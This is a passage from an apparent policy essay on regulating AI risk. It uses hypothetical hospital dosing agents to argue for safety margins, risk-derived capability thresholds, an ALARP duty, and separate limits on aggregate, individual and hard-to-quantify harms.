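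Another response is to add a safety margin. The EU code of practice requires one, to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of a model's abilities and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave out the margin when they apply their own thresholds. For the dosing agents, the regulator might require the developer's estimate to be no more than 5 equivalent deaths a year, to be confident that the true figure was below 10.

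Capability thresholds can still be useful if the regulator derives them from a limit on risk. For example, the regulator might require a pharmacist to approve every dose until an independent test showed that the monitors caught at least nine in ten flaws. The developer could test this condition directly, and the regulator could explain why it chose nine in ten. If new evidence changed the estimate, the regulator would know which threshold to revise.

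### Benefits and scattered harms

The agents prevent 730 deaths a year, far more than they cause under any of the estimates above. Keeping them out of hospitals because of the slope-2 line would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, as Germany's nuclear closures may have done.

The FRONTIER Act would define acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The dosing agents would easily meet this standard, but so would a fleet that caused 700 deaths a year and prevented 730, even if its developer could cheaply prevent most of the 700 deaths. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the agents' separate errors, so a regulator would compare all the benefits with only part of the harm.

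An ALARP duty would handle cheap improvements better than a limit alone. If staging updates costs $5 million a year and prevents harm worth about $23 million, the developer should do it even though the fleet already meets the limit. The regulator could also let hospitals use the fleet under stricter conditions while the developer made a shared failure less likely, instead of choosing between approval and a ban.

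A limit on large failures alone would leave scattered harm uncontrolled. Raman and colleagues expect the most probable serious harms to come from the cumulative effects of AI in critical areas, such as widespread discrimination or job losses. The regulator therefore needs a second limit, on total expected harm per year, much as FERC checks a dam's expected deaths as well as its FN curve. A cap on individual risk would also protect patients at an unusually dangerous hospital, where deaths might hardly affect the fleet's average.

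Both limits need a fixed baseline. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors did. Such comparisons can hide a gradual rise in total risk, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed yearly limit would reveal the rise, but only if someone added up the harm from all the models in use.

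Discrimination and declining trust are hard to convert into equivalent deaths, and an invented conversion rate could hide them in a total made up mostly of accidents. Ziosi and colleagues note that most companies judge each risk separately in their frameworks and don't make clear how to combine the results. The regulator could keep a separate limit for harms that are hard to convert, such as a limit on the share of patients whom the agents treat differently without a medical reason. The fleet would then have to meet every limit, so a low risk of mass poisoning could not make up for thousands of minor cases of unfair treatment.
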